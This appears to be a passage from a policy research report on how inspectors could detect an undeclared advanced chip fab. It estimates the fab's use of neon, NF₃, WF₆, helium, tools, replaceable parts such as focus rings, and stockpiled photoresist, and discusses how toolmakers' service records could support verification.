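Neon is an imperfect signature of chip production. Chipmaking takes about three quarters of the supply, and a DUV laser cannot run well without it, but most of the remainder goes to industrial lasers, eye surgery and displays. A verifier could exclude some of those buyers by tracking the ready-mixed laser gas instead of pure neon, though not all, since eye surgeons also use ArF lasers.

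Neon purchases are hard to interpret because every ordinary chipmaker with DUV scanners is a lawful buyer and because use per laser can change so much. In 2015, fabs halved their consumption in about four months without halving their output. A declared fab with ten lasers could do the same today, keep ordering at the old rate and send the surplus to ten lasers at an undeclared site. Inspectors could compare orders with each laser's gas logs, but they would have to trust the logs.

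A hidden fab could also reduce its neon orders by recycling. With 90 percent recycling, the reference fab would need to buy only 2 to 5 cubic metres a month, less than one cylinder. Price would not deter it either. At Ukraine's average export value in 2021 of 228 dollars per cubic metre, the fab would spend 5,000 to 10,000 dollars a month without recycling, and a tenfold price rise would bring this to around 100,000 dollars. Laser-ready mixtures cost more, but the difference would matter little to a state willing to build a secret fab.

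In 2014, a verifier could have learned a good deal about chip production from the sales records of a few Ukrainian neon purifiers. Chinese fabs can now buy neon from Chinese purifiers, so their purchases may not appear in those records. Neon records might still reveal a fab in a country with no declared DUV scanners, because an order for ArF laser gas there would need an explanation.

### Etching and chamber cleaning

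Many etching tools use fluorocarbons, compounds of carbon and fluorine. A plasma breaks the molecules apart, and the fluorine combines with silicon in the film to form a gas that pumps remove. The carbon fragments leave a thin coating on the walls of the trench. Ions striking straight down keep the bottom clear, so the trench gets deeper without getting much wider. Engineers choose the gas partly for its ratio of fluorine to carbon. Carbon tetrafluoride, with four fluorine atoms to one carbon, etches quickly, while hexafluorobutadiene, with six fluorine atoms to four carbons, better protects the walls of deep, narrow holes.

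Deposition tools use a different fluorine compound, nitrogen trifluoride (NF₃), to clean their chambers. The film that a tool grows on the wafer also coats the chamber, and flakes of it can fall on later wafers. Between batches, or even between single wafers, the tool splits NF₃ in a plasma, and the freed fluorine turns the deposits into gas. A fab with more deposition steps, such as a DUV fab that relies on self-aligned patterning, therefore needs more NF₃ even if it prints the same number of layers.

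Powell's commentary *Ever heard of Fluorspar?* lists NF₃ and electronic-grade hydrogen fluoride among the materials whose production is concentrated in China and whose use there is rising fast. Powell presents this as a risk to foreign chipmakers, but for a verifier it would mean that much of the gas never crosses a border. Powell gives no market shares, however, and South Korean companies also produce large amounts of NF₃.

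Fabs release some of the fluorinated gases they use, but atmospheric measurements could at most show that a country's reports were badly wrong, because one fab releases too little to detect. NF₃ and carbon tetrafluoride are strong greenhouse gases that stay in the air for centuries or far longer, so monitoring stations can measure them, and researchers can run weather models backwards from the readings to estimate how much each region released. A verifier could compare such an estimate with the use that declared fabs report. Suppose the reference fab used 250 grams of NF₃ per wafer, about ten tonnes a year, and released 1 percent of it, about 100 kilograms, after its tools and exhaust burners had destroyed the rest. If a country released 500 tonnes in all and the estimate was uncertain by 10 percent, the uncertainty would equal the emissions of 500 such fabs. These figures are assumptions,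 but no plausible change to them would make one fab detectable. Display plants also release NF₃, and aluminium smelters release carbon tetrafluoride. Even a large discrepancy would not show whether the country had hidden a fab or overstated how well its declared fabs destroy their waste gas.

### Deposition gases

Tungsten hexafluoride (WF₆) carries tungsten into the deposition chamber. On the hot wafer it reacts with hydrogen or silane, leaving solid tungsten in the tiny holes that connect transistors to the wiring above them. The fluorine leaves as a gas.

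Four companies dominate published capacity figures for WF₆. The capacities come from the Korean publication The Elec, as relayed by CNews. Each company's share is its part of the four companies' combined capacity.

| Maker | Country | Capacity, tonnes a year | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peric Special Gases | China | 2,200 | 34% |
| SK Specialty | South Korea | 2,000 | 31% |
| Kanto Denka | Japan | 1,400 | 22% |
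| Foosung | South Korea | 900 | 14% |

CNews gives world use of "tungsten" as 7,000 to 8,000 tonnes a year. This must mean WF₆, since the figure is close to the WF₆ makers' combined capacity of 6,500 tonnes. The industry ships roughly 119 million 300 mm wafer equivalents a year, so this is about 63 grams per wafer. At this rate the reference fab would use around 200 kilograms a month.

The fab would probably use much less tungsten hexafluoride (WF₆), because flash memory makers account for a large part of demand. Their chips stack hundreds of layers and use tungsten throughout, while a logic wafer needs far less. A tungsten film 200 nanometres thick over a whole 300 mm wafer takes 0.44 grams of WF₆ if none is wasted. Assuming three such films per wafer, and that only a fifth of the gas ends up as tungsten on the wafer, the fab would need about 7 grams per wafer, or some 20 kilograms a month.

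The purity of the gas ordered somewhat narrows the range of possible buyers. According to The Elec, solar cells and very old chip processes can use gas that is 99.9 or 99.99 percent pure, chips between 28 and 14 nm need 99.999 percent, and logic below 7 nm and flash memory with more than 200 layers need at least 99.9999 percent. The reference fab's 7 nm-class process falls between the last two groups. If it could use 99.999 percent gas, its orders would look like those of many less advanced fabs. If it needed the higher grade, the other buyers of that grade would include the world's largest memory makers.

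A shortage of tungsten hexafluoride (WF₆) in 2026 has strengthened China's position. China produces more than 80 percent of the world's tungsten and has restricted exports, and by March Japanese and South Korean WF₆ makers had raised prices by 70 to 90 percent. IT Magazine's *Chinas Exportbeschränkungen könnten zu weiteren Chip-Preissteigerungen führen* reported that Japanese stocks of the gas would last only until July. By June the price had reportedly risen more than 200 percent, ahead of Japanese output cuts (Read, 2026, *Key Semiconductor Gas WF₆ Prices Reportedly Surge Over 200% as Supply Tightens*). Peric is expanding (Liu, 2026, *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands*), and DIGITIMES's *AI memory demand lifts WF6 prices* (2026) describes Peric's move to market-based pricing in July.

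Chinese suppliers already meet more than 65 percent of China's needs, and, as with wafers, foreign makers' records would cover a shrinking part of the market. One of them, Peric, belongs to a state-owned shipbuilding group, so a verifier would be relying on the books of a company that answers to the government under suspicion.

Silane, a compound of silicon and hydrogen, supplies silicon for many films, including insulating oxide. Dichlorosilane, the subject of a Chinese trade case against Japanese makers, reacts with ammonia to form silicon nitride, a hard insulator, and can also supply silicon for epitaxial layers. The quantities are small. A 100-nanometre nitride film takes about 0.05 grams of dichlorosilane before waste. If 90 percent of the gas is wasted, ten such films would use about 5 grams per wafer, or 15 kilograms a month for the reference fab. Solar manufacturers buy silane in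 bulk, and nearly every fab uses both gases.

### Hydrogen, helium and nitrogen

Besides replacing neon in an EUV machine, hydrogen reacts with tin to form a gas, which keeps the metal from building up on the mirror that collects the light. Each machine needs a steady flow, but refineries and fertiliser plants handle hydrogen on a much larger scale, and a fab could make its own from water. Hydrogen orders would therefore add nothing to what a verifier learned from the EUV scanner itself.

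Fabs use helium to cool the backs of wafers, find leaks and purge equipment. Danish Faruqui, head of the consultancy Fab Economics, estimates in Business Today's *China's helium export ban rattles semiconductor supply chain* that a wafer took 8 to 10 litres of liquid helium at 45 nm and takes about 240 at 2 nm. He probably means litres of gas, because a litre of liquid helium becomes roughly 700 litres of gas, and if every wafer used 8 litres of liquid, the industry would need more than three times the 190 million cubic metres the world produces in a year.

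If his figures are volumes of gas, and 7 nm falls somewhere between the two generations, the reference fab would use about 30 to 780 cubic metres of helium a month. Hospitals use large amounts of helium in magnetic resonance scanners, so an order of this size would be weak evidence of chip production. Supply is as concentrated as neon's once was, with Qatar providing nearly a third. Fighting in the Middle East cut Qatar's output in 2026, and the Swiss valve maker VAT then told Reuters that production at its own and other companies was already suffering (*Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say*, 2026).

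The largest flow of gas in a fab is usually nitrogen, which keeps air and moisture out of the tools. Big fabs often get it from an air separation plant next door. A verifier would learn little from nitrogen sales, but might look for such a plant in satellite images of a suspect site, because its tall, insulated columns are hard to hide. Steelworks and chemical plants have air separation plants too, so a state could make its own look less suspicious by building the fab beside a steelworks or chemical plant.

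### Whether any gas stands out

No gas here is both indispensable to an advanced fab and rare among other buyers. ArF laser gas, the purest grade of WF₆ and hexafluorobutadiene come closest. Few firms outside the chip industry need any of them, but memory makers buy all three in far larger amounts than the reference fab would. The monthly needs are estimates based on the assumptions above, and the NF₃ figure is the least certain.

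| Gas | Reference fab's need a month | Who else buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Neon, in laser gas | 23–45 m³, or 2–5 m³ with 90% recycling | Every fab with DUV scanners, makers of other lasers, eye clinics |
| NF₃ | About 800 kg | Most fabs, display and solar makers |
| WF₆ | 20–200 kg | Memory makers above all |
| Dichlorosilane | About 15 kg | Most fabs |
| Helium | 30–780 m³ | Hospitals, laboratories, most fabs |

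Suppliers' records may be more useful to inspectors than the quantities of gas. Chipmakers test each new source of laser gas before they use it, so a purifier or gas blender should know which fabs have received its product. Suppliers normally deliver many of these gases in cylinders that they own and want back. A cylinder of WF₆ that left for a declared fab and came back late, or from a different address, would be a specific lead. A hidden fab could avoid leaving this evidence by getting its gas through a declared fab and returning the empty cylinders the same way.

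## Etch and deposition tools and their replacement parts

A hidden fab that gets its gas through a declared neighbour still needs its own machines. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, puts equipment at 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced fab. Besides scanners, a fab has many machines that etch, coat, clean, polish or inspect wafers. It has to regularly replace the parts of these machines that plasma, friction and corrosive gases wear out.

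### What the machines do

An etching tool is usually a group of vacuum chambers around a robot arm that moves wafers in and out. Each chamber follows a recipe, which *Predicting Time-to-Failure of Plasma Etching Equipment using Machine Learning* (2019) defines as a sequence of preset process parameters, such as pressure, gas mixture and voltage. Engineers tend to reserve a chamber for one material because residue from one etch can spoil the next.

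Some deposition tools form a film from reacting gases, and others knock atoms off a metal target onto the wafer. The slowest deposition tools build the film one atomic layer at a time. Cleaning tools spray acids and water onto spinning wafers to remove particles and residue. Polishing tools press the wafer face down against a rotating pad wet with abrasive slurry, which flattens the surface for the next exposure. Inspection and measurement tools, which leave the wafer unchanged, look for defects and check line widths, film thickness and the alignment between layers, usually on a sample of wafers.

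### How many the reference fab needs

The smallest number of tools follows from the work they have to do:

tools = wafers a month × passes per wafer ÷ (wafers an hour × working hours a month)

If tools process wafers for 500 of the roughly 730 hours in a month, with the rest lost to maintenance, breakdowns and waiting, the reference fab has to move 6.5 wafers an hour through every step. The passes and speeds in the table are assumptions about a 7 nm-class process, not published figures.

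| Tool | Passes per wafer | Wafers an hour per tool | Fewest tools | With half as many again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | 100 | 30 | 22 | 33 |
| Deposition | 80 | 20 | 26 | 39 |
| Cleaning | 150 | 100 | 10 | 15 |
| Polishing | 20 | 25 | 5 | 8 |
| Inspection and measurement | 40 | 20 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | | | 76 | 115 |

The last column allows for etchers not being freely interchangeable. The same method gives nine scanners at 100 wafers an hour, close to the ten assumed for the neon estimate. The total could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since halving the assumed speeds would double it.

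The formula predicts only eight machines for a fab a tenth the size, but such a fab still needs at least one of every kind. If the process calls for forty kinds of tool, the fab needs at least forty machines, about a third as many as the reference fab has. Machines are therefore better evidence of a small fab than wafers or resist.

The reference fab's machines would still be a small share of what China buys. Assuming an average of 5 million dollars for each of the 115 tools and 50 million for each of ten scanners, they would cost about 1.1 billion dollars. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese customers spent 38 billion on the products and services of the five largest toolmakers in 2024. The fab's immersion scanners would be equally inconspicuous, since it needs about four and McGuire counts 90 that China bought from ASML in 2024.

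### Who sells them

The five largest toolmakers are ASML, the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Together they hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market.

| Tool | Main foreign makers | Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|
| Etching | Lam, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | AMEC, Naura |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron | Naura, Piotech |
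| Cleaning | Tokyo Electron, Lam | ACM Research (US-listed, mostly based in Shanghai), Naura |
| Polishing | Applied Materials, Ebara | Hwatsing |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied Materials | Small makers, mostly for older processes |

The Chinese firms have grown fast. Naura's revenue rose from 6 billion yuan in 2020 to 27 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to a Nikkei Asia analysis relayed by Tom's Hardware in *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*. AMEC's revenue rose by more than a third in 2025, to 12.4 billion yuan. ECNS reports that the Japanese research firm Global Net ranked Naura fifth in the world that year, although the ranking is partly based on estimates.

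Estimates of Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market depend on what they count. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) cites a Chinese research firm that puts it at about 23 percent of annual spending on new tools and 35 percent of the tools installed in fabs. Lower prices for Chinese tools could explain the gap. Bernstein estimates that the share by sales rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

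This growth could remove most of the reference fab from foreign sales records. If the state bought all its etching, deposition, cleaning and polishing tools from Chinese firms, foreign makers would have sold it only 30 of the fab's 125 machines (20 inspection tools and ten scanners). Those 30 would be the hardest to replace with Chinese ones. According to McGuire, American and allied firms hold the entire market for the most advanced inspection tools, and a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing finer than 90 nm chips. A verifier short of time might therefore do best to start with KLA's customer list.

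Some Chinese toolmakers also have close ties to the fabs they supply. The House Select Committee found that an investment company owned by the city of Shenzhen controls both SiCarrier, which makes many kinds of chip tools, and several fabs linked to Huawei. SiCarrier could therefore supply a tool to one of those fabs without any independent seller having a record of it.

McGuire reports that Chinese toolmakers still buy assemblies such as vacuum pumps and radio-frequency generators from Japan and other allied countries. These assemblies are now scarce, and Wang (2026), in *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months*, describes shortages of specialised components that are lengthening tool deliveries. A verifier who could see component makers' order books might spot a toolmaker that bought more components than its reported machine sales required, but many of these components also go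 into equipment for other industries.

### Parts that wear out

The lives of focus rings in the table come from TheElec. The other lives are rough assumptions.

| Part | What it does | How it wears | Life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus ring | Surrounds the wafer in an etch chamber and keeps the plasma even at its edge | Plasma erodes it | 10–12 days in silicon, 15–20 in silicon carbide |
| Electrostatic chuck | Holds the wafer flat with electric charge while helium cools its back | Plasma and contact with wafers damage the surface | A year or more |
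| Quartz and silicon chamber parts | Line the chamber and confine the plasma | Plasma eats into them and deposits build up | Weeks to months |
| Showerhead | Spreads gas over the wafer through hundreds of small holes | The holes widen | 500 to 1,200 hours of plasma |
| Vacuum pump | Removes gas and by-products | Dust and corrosive gas damage moving parts | One to three years before a rebuild |
| Polishing pad | Carries slurry across the wafer | Its rough surface wears smooth | About 1,000 wafers |
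| Laser chamber | Holds the gas and electrodes of a DUV laser | The electrodes erode | About 30 billion pulses |

Focus rings are the most useful of these for counting because they wear out quickly. *Effects of the focus ring on uniformity in capacitively coupled plasma etching* explains that fabs need them because electrical conditions change sharply at the wafer's edge. Without a ring, this change would bend the paths of the ions, and chips near the edge would be badly etched. The problem returns as the ring erodes. Companies other than the toolmakers also sell rings. CoorsTek's *Ceramic Components for Plasma Etch Equipment*, for example, offers silicon carbide ones, so a verifier would have to look well beyond the five big companies.

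### From parts to running hours

Regular replacement lets a verifier estimate how hard a fab is working:

hours run per tool = parts bought a month × life per part ÷ number of tools

If each of the reference fab's 33 etchers has four chambers, the fab has 132 chambers with one ring each. TheElec does not give the operating conditions behind its figures, but if the 11-day midpoint for silicon describes a chamber running round the clock, a ring lasts 264 hours. A verifier who learns that the fab buys 164 silicon rings a month can then estimate that each chamber runs for 164 × 264 / 132 = 328 hours, or 45 percent of the month. At the assumed 30 wafers an hour per etcher and 100 passes per wafer, 33 etchers running that long would process 3,250 wafers a month, which is the fab's actual output and amounts to about 20 wafers per ring.

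The range of ring lives adds a modest error: the estimate is 298 hours if a ring lasts 10 days and 358 if it lasts 12. Mistaking the ring material would cause a larger error. If the 164 rings were silicon carbide, the chambers would have run for 447 to 596 hours, and the verifier would have underestimated output by 27 to 45 percent.

The verifier does not know how many tools an undeclared fab has, but can still estimate the total hours its chambers ran by multiplying the number of replacement parts by the life of each part. Output depends on that total. Dividing it by the number of chambers is more useful for a declared fab whose tools inspectors have counted. If the result is more than the 730 hours in a month per chamber, the fab must be stockpiling rings, wasting them or sending them elsewhere.

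A careful cheat would stay well below that limit. A declared fab ten times the size of the reference fab would have 1,320 etch chambers and need 1,640 rings a month. If it also bought the 164 rings that the hidden fab needs, the estimate would rise from 328 hours to 361. Uncertainty about ring life alone is almost as large as that difference, so the verifier could not confidently distinguish diversion from rings wearing out a little early.

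Polishing pad use indicates how many wafers a fab has polished rather than how many hours its tools have run. The reference fab polishes wafers 65,000 times a month, so it would need about 65 pads a month if each pad lasted 1,000 wafers and each polish used only one pad. Laser chambers would probably be more informative. If a laser fires 6,000 pulses a second for about ten seconds per wafer exposure, the fab's 114,000 immersion exposures a month would take nearly seven billion pulses, and it would use up about three ArF chambers a year. Cymer and Gigaphoton, the main suppliers, could say which customers had ordered chambers, and the laser's pulse counter would show how much each chamber had been used. But the fab would need so few chambers that a state could buy several years' supply before monitoring began.

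### What distorts the estimate

Refurbishing parts lets a fab buy fewer new ones without lowering output. Specialist workshops can resurface worn chucks, strip deposits from quartz parts and rebuild pumps. If a fab had half its worn chucks repaired instead of replaced, a verifier who counted only new ones would underestimate its tools' running time by half. Workshop records and gas residue in pumps sent for rebuilding could also provide evidence, but a state could set up a workshop inside the hidden fab.

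Copied parts do not appear in foreign makers' records. Pan reported in *Tech war* that after Lam stopped supplying the flash memory maker Yangtze Memory (YMTC), YMTC asked Chinese toolmakers to develop substitute parts, including electrostatic chucks. A silicon ring is simpler than a chuck because it has no electrodes or cooling channels, so a country that can grow large silicon crystals could probably make its own rings.

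Second-hand tools are another source of parts. A fab can strip one machine to keep another running, and the verifier sees only the purchase of the old tool, which may have happened years earlier. Used parts can also improve a machine. A later report by the House Select Committee on the CCP cites Financial Times reporting that Chinese fabs used second-hand components and independent engineers to upgrade older ASML scanners well enough to sustain 7 nm production.

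Part life changes with recipes and materials. A stronger plasma etches deep holes faster but also erodes the ring faster, so the same number of rings could mean fewer wafers. TheElec reports that Samsung has been testing boron carbide rings to replace silicon carbide ones because they should last longer. A verifier would therefore need an up-to-date figure for part life at each fab. Inspectors could calculate it for a declared fab by comparing its maintenance log with its wafer counts. They would have no such log for a hidden fab, so they would have to use a figure from a similar declared one.

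### Toolmakers' service records

Maintenance visits may give a verifier more information than part counts, because they place a particular machine at a known address on a known date. A service engineer normally notes the machine's serial number, its running hours, the fault and the parts replaced. Where the customer allows it, the toolmaker also reads sensor data remotely and sends software updates.

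These records matter because governments have trouble checking where a tool is after it is sold. According to the later committee report, American officials need permission from Chinese authorities for a verification visit, may wait weeks or months for it, and then travel under escort. A toolmaker's service engineers visit much more often. McGuire reports that allied toolmakers keep staff at advanced Chinese fabs, including those of SMIC and Huawei.

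A verifier could search the records for machines that no longer appear in them. If a toolmaker sold an etcher four years ago and has since had no service call, parts order or software request for it, the owner may have retired it, resold it, maintained it without help or moved it to a hidden fab. There could be hundreds of such machines, so the search would produce a list of places to ask about, not evidence against any one of them. A state that expected this check could keep a hidden machine in the records by ordering parts for it at its old address.

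Parts sent to repair centres are harder to trace to a particular fab. ASML has a repair centre in Beijing, and the House Select Committee found that ASML's applications for American export licences in 2023 and 2024 sometimes listed both its Chinese repair subsidiaries and two restricted fabs as recipients of the same items. A verifier could not tell from such licences alone which fab would get a given part, but ASML's service records should show where it went.

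### What happened when service stopped

Since October 2022, US rules have barred American companies from servicing tools in advanced Chinese fabs. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA began withdrawing engineers on 12 October, according to Han and Ke's *Major US fab toolmakers withdrawing staff from China plants*. KLA and Lam pulled dozens of support staff out of YMTC and paused upgrades of its tools, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*, citing the Wall Street Journal.

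Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* reported that YMTC had tried to buy all the equipment and spare parts it could in the preceding weeks, but could no longer call on the suppliers to install them. Its chairman later suggested that toolmakers should buy back machines they could not keep running. By 2024 YMTC was relying more on AMEC, Naura and Piotech but still needed key tools from ASML and Lam, according to TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024). YMTC kept producing, although its latest chips made with Chinese equipment had more defects and lower yields.

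SMIC's most advanced fab did better. McGuire describes it as completely cut off from American technology, yet it kept operating, expanded and improved its yields, partly because Dutch and Japanese companies continued to sell to it and service its machines. Neither case therefore shows what happens when a fab loses all foreign support. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV scanners running without ASML. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), who favoured tighter controls, predicted in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that existing advanced fabs would be badly handicapped, and perhaps inoperable within six months, if the United States also blocked allied equipment and service.

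The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would end maintenance, software updates and spare parts for ASML's machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). IO+ also reports critics' view that Chinese chipmakers could take the machines apart and copy them. A pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times expects Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company, to take over the machines and hire ASML's local staff.

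A service ban would make a hidden fab harder to keep running, but it would also make it harder for a verifier to notice a scanner missing from a declared fab. ASML's engineers would stop visiting, and its knowledge of where more than 300 DUV machines are and how much they run would begin to go out of date. The American withdrawal has already had this effect on knowledge of etching and deposition tools. Lam's finance chief told investors that its flash memory customer in China "went away" in 2023, and Lam probably has little direct knowledge of what that customer's machines have done since.

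## Allowing for stockpiles

In the weeks before American engineers left YMTC in 2022, the company tried to buy all the spare parts it could. A state planning a hidden fab could stockpile spare parts years ahead, along with wafers, gases and resist. While that stock lasted, the fab would place no orders for a verifier to notice. How long the fab could run would depend on how much it had stored and how well each input keeps.

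### The run-time rule

For each input,

run time = the smaller of (stock ÷ monthly use) and (remaining storage life)

The fab stops when the first essential input runs out. The reference fab uses 3,900 wafers a month, so a stock of 46,800 lasts twelve months. If a resist keeps for only six months, a three-year supply lasts six months and the fab has to throw the rest away.

The rule uses remaining storage life because a chemical has usually been stored for some time before it reaches the buyer. MicroChemicals' *Overview of the possible critical shelf lifes for photoresists* (2021), a notice from a German distributor, says most of the company's resists keep for 12 months from production, but the company guarantees only three months from delivery. The manufacturer produces the resists in large batches, sometimes four or five months apart. A chipmaker that buys directly from the manufacturer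 would normally get fresher stock.

A fab that is already running can keep its stock fresh by using the oldest bottles first and replacing them, so it can have up to one storage life's worth of resist when supply stops. But if a fab were still a year from completion, most of the resist bought before the cut-off would expire before the first wafer arrived.

### How long each input keeps

Makers of immersion resist rarely publish storage lives, so these figures come from the press. TrendForce cites a Commercial Times report that high-end resists last three to six months, which makes stockpiling "nearly impossible". A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times says photoresists in general last six to twelve months and also considers large stockpiles unrealistic.

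Data sheets exist for some KrF resists, but they are two decades old. Rohm and Haas Electronic Materials' *UV6 Positive DUV Photoresist* (2004) gives a shelf life of more than six months when the resist is stored between −1 and 10 °C. For two of the company's other resists, *UV26 Positive DUV Photoresist* (2004) gives six months and *UVN30 Negative Resist Datasheet* gives nine. Kayaku Advanced Materials' *Shelf Life Policy* gives 13 months for most developers and resist removers and 24 for some.

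EUV resist might keep reasonably well. Inpria stored an early metal-oxide resist at room temperature, printed fine lines with it at intervals, and found no systematic loss of performance over 15 weeks. The test ended there, so the resist could keep for much longer.

In the table, "assumed" marks rough estimates not taken from data sheets. Times are in months, and the last two columns assume the stock was fresh when supply stopped.

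| Input | Storage conditions | Storage life | Run time, one year's stock | Run time, three years' stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion ArF resist | Cold and dark | 3–6 | 3–6 | 3–6 |
| KrF resist | −1 to 10 °C, dark | 6–9 | 6–9 | 6–9 |
| g-line and i-line resist | 5–10 °C for demanding uses, dark | 6–12 | 6–12 | 6–12 |
| EUV metal-oxide resist (EUV version only) | Room temperature | At least 3.5 | At least 3.5 | At least 3.5 |
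| Polishing slurry (assumed) | Above freezing, with occasional stirring | 6–12 | 6–12 | 6–12 |
| Hydrogen peroxide (assumed) | Cool, in vented containers | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Developer | Airtight, above freezing | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| Ready-mixed laser gas (assumed) | Cylinders | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| Wafers (assumed) | Sealed boxes | 12–24, longer after recleaning | 12 | 12–36 |
| NF₃ and WF₆ (assumed) | Dry cylinders | 36 or more | 12 | 36 |
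| Neon, helium, sulphuric acid (assumed) | Sound cylinders or sealed drums | Many years | 12 | 36 |
| Mask blanks without resist (assumed) | Clean sealed boxes | Many years | 12 | 36 |
| Silicon, quartz and ceramic spare parts (assumed) | Clean packaging | Many years | 12 | 36 |

The reference fab would stop first for lack of usable immersion resist, after three to six months, whether the state had stored one year's supply or three. The next shortages would be of KrF resist and perhaps slurry. Most other inputs would last about as long as the state had planned for. Three years' supply comes to about 5,600 boxes of wafers, 29 tonnes of NF₃, 5,900 focus rings and 100 to 250 cylinders of neon, which would all fit in an ordinary warehouse.

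Mask blanks keep for a much shorter time once they are coated with resist. Qian, Chan and colleagues (2002), in *Photomask blank shelf-life study on e-beam chemically amplified resists*, warned that ageing of the coating would affect line widths on advanced masks. Sullivan, Racette and colleagues (2005), in *Post coat delay effects on chemically amplified resists and storage condition impacts*, compared foil bags, dry nitrogen and boxes of two materials, and found that the box material made a large difference. A state could avoid the problem by storing uncoated blanks or, better, finished masks.

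### Making resist last longer

A chemical changes gradually both before and after its expiry date, which marks the end of a guarantee. MicroChemicals' *Storage and Handling of Photoresists and Ancillaries* explains that an undemanding process can use a resist long after that date with no significant effect. A process that pushes the resist to its limits may need a different light dose or development time even before the date. The reference fab's finest layers need such a process, so its engineers would have to keep readjusting it as the stock aged.

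Refrigeration can make stored chemicals last longer. Shin-Etsu MicroSi's *CEM Temperature and Shelf life Requirements* (2004) lists storage lives for coatings that users spread over resist to sharpen the image. Refrigeration doubles the life of five of them, triples that of one and quadruples that of another, from three months to twelve. The company advises against refrigerating two others. These gains fit a rule of thumb that many reactions halve in speed with every 10 °C of cooling, as cooling from 20 to 3 °C would slow them about threefold.

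A hidden fab could not count on the same gain, because the storage lives of KrF resists already assume refrigeration. By the same rule of thumb, a freezer at −15 °C might extend a six-month storage life to two years, but only if nothing in the liquid crystallised or separated. Rohm and Haas's lower limit of −1 °C suggests that the company did not want customers to store resist that cold.

Buyers can also retest old stock. Kayaku Advanced Materials, which sells its own and other firms' resists, may extend the life of an eligible batch if the customer supplies the product name, part number and lot number. A hidden fab could hardly send in those details, but it could test the resist itself by coating a few wafers and measuring the printed lines. Particles might be a more serious problem, because in the older resists that MicroChemicals describes, the light-sensitive ingredient gradually comes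 out of solution, and filtering out the particles does not put it back.

Particles would reduce yield more at a fab that makes very large dies than at most others. A 40 percent yield on an 800-square-millimetre die implies about 0.11 fatal defects per square centimetre. If particles from old resist added another 0.05, the yield would fall to about 27 percent. A state in a hurry might accept losing a third of the fab's output, though a commercial chipmaker would not.

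A state could get around the limit more thoroughly by storing the ingredients separately and mixing them when needed. Assuming, as before, that immersion resist is 5 percent solids, three years' supply for the reference fab contains only 200 to 600 kilograms of resin and other solids. These would probably keep for years as cold, dry powder, and fabs can buy fresh solvent from ordinary chemical suppliers. More simply, the state could store resist as a concentrate and thin it shortly before use, since MicroChemicals warns that dilution speeds up ageing.

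Mixing resist to the standard of a 7 nm process requires very pure ingredients, fine filters and much practice. Even when an established supplier changes a material's ingredients, Samsung and SK hynix typically take about a year to approve it again, and longer for leading-edge processes, according to TrendForce's *Japan Photoresist Suppliers Flag Shortage Amid >40% Middle East Naphtha Reliance* (2026). A hidden fab would therefore have to develop its own mixture while it could still buy the finished product for comparison. A cautious verifier might assume that stored resist could last up to two years, or longer if a resist maker helped the state.

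### What chipmakers and states have stored

Commercial stocks are far smaller than a secret programme would need. TrendForce, drawing on the South China Morning Post, reports that major chipmakers keep several weeks to a few months of key materials. If Japanese resist became scarce, those stocks and partial replacement from the United States could support output for about six months. TrendForce's *Korea’s High-Purity CO₂ Inventory Reportedly Falls Below One Month* (2026) reports that South Korean chipmakers and their gas suppliers each normally hold about two weeks' supply of the very pure carbon dioxide that advanced fabs use in cleaning. Samsung alone uses about 1,800 to 2,000 tonnes a month, so a larger reserve would take up a lot of space.

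A resist shortage in 2021 also suggests that Chinese fabs kept little in reserve. SMM's *High end photoresist is urgent again* cites unnamed industry insiders who said that an earthquake off Fukushima had damaged Shin-Etsu's KrF line, and that the company had stopped supplying some fabs, leaving Chinese chipmakers badly short. The evidence is weak, but it fits the report that SMIC's efficiency fell when Shin-Etsu's deliveries paused.

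Chinese fabs probably hold larger stocks today. If Japan now takes 90 days to review resist exports, as Báo Mới reports, an honest fab has good reason to keep more than three months' supply of any resist that lasts that long. Large stocks alone therefore no longer look suspicious.

The clearest case of buying ahead of controls is still YMTC's in 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American system allows such purchases because the government takes time to draft controls, which may give buyers warning, and can then issue general licences that let some sales continue for a while. The service infers that Chinese firms may be able to stockpile tools and chips, but gives no quantities.

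Sales figures are consistent with stockpiling of tools but do not prove it. Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that China's share of Tokyo Electron's revenue fell from 50 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 27 percent in a recent January–March quarter. Such a fall could follow a rush to buy tools before new controls. Nikkei attributes the wider decline in Japanese toolmakers' Chinese sales to Beijing's support for domestic suppliers, and both causes may have contributed. Import statistics have the same limitation because they do not distinguish machines in storage from machines on production lines.

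A state could also store chips instead of inputs, since finished chips keep much longer than photoresist. The Congressional Research Service notes that, in 2020, China's antitrust regulator required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors, which may help them build reserves. A government could also run its known fabs at full speed before signing an agreement and hide part of the output. The verifier would then have to find an undeclared stock of chips, with no undeclared fab to detect.

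### The opening inventory

A state could time its stockpiling well, because it would be negotiating the date on which monitoring began. Even a few months' supply would be significant. If the reference fab were already running when its supplies stopped and had six months of usable resist, it could finish about half a million dies. That is enough for 200,000 accelerators, or twenty times the 10,000 H100-equivalents that would matter under the MIRI draft.

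A fab that started up on the day its supplies stopped would produce less. Each wafer takes about three months to process, so only wafers that entered in the first three months could be finished before the resist expired. The fab would still make about 100,000 accelerators.

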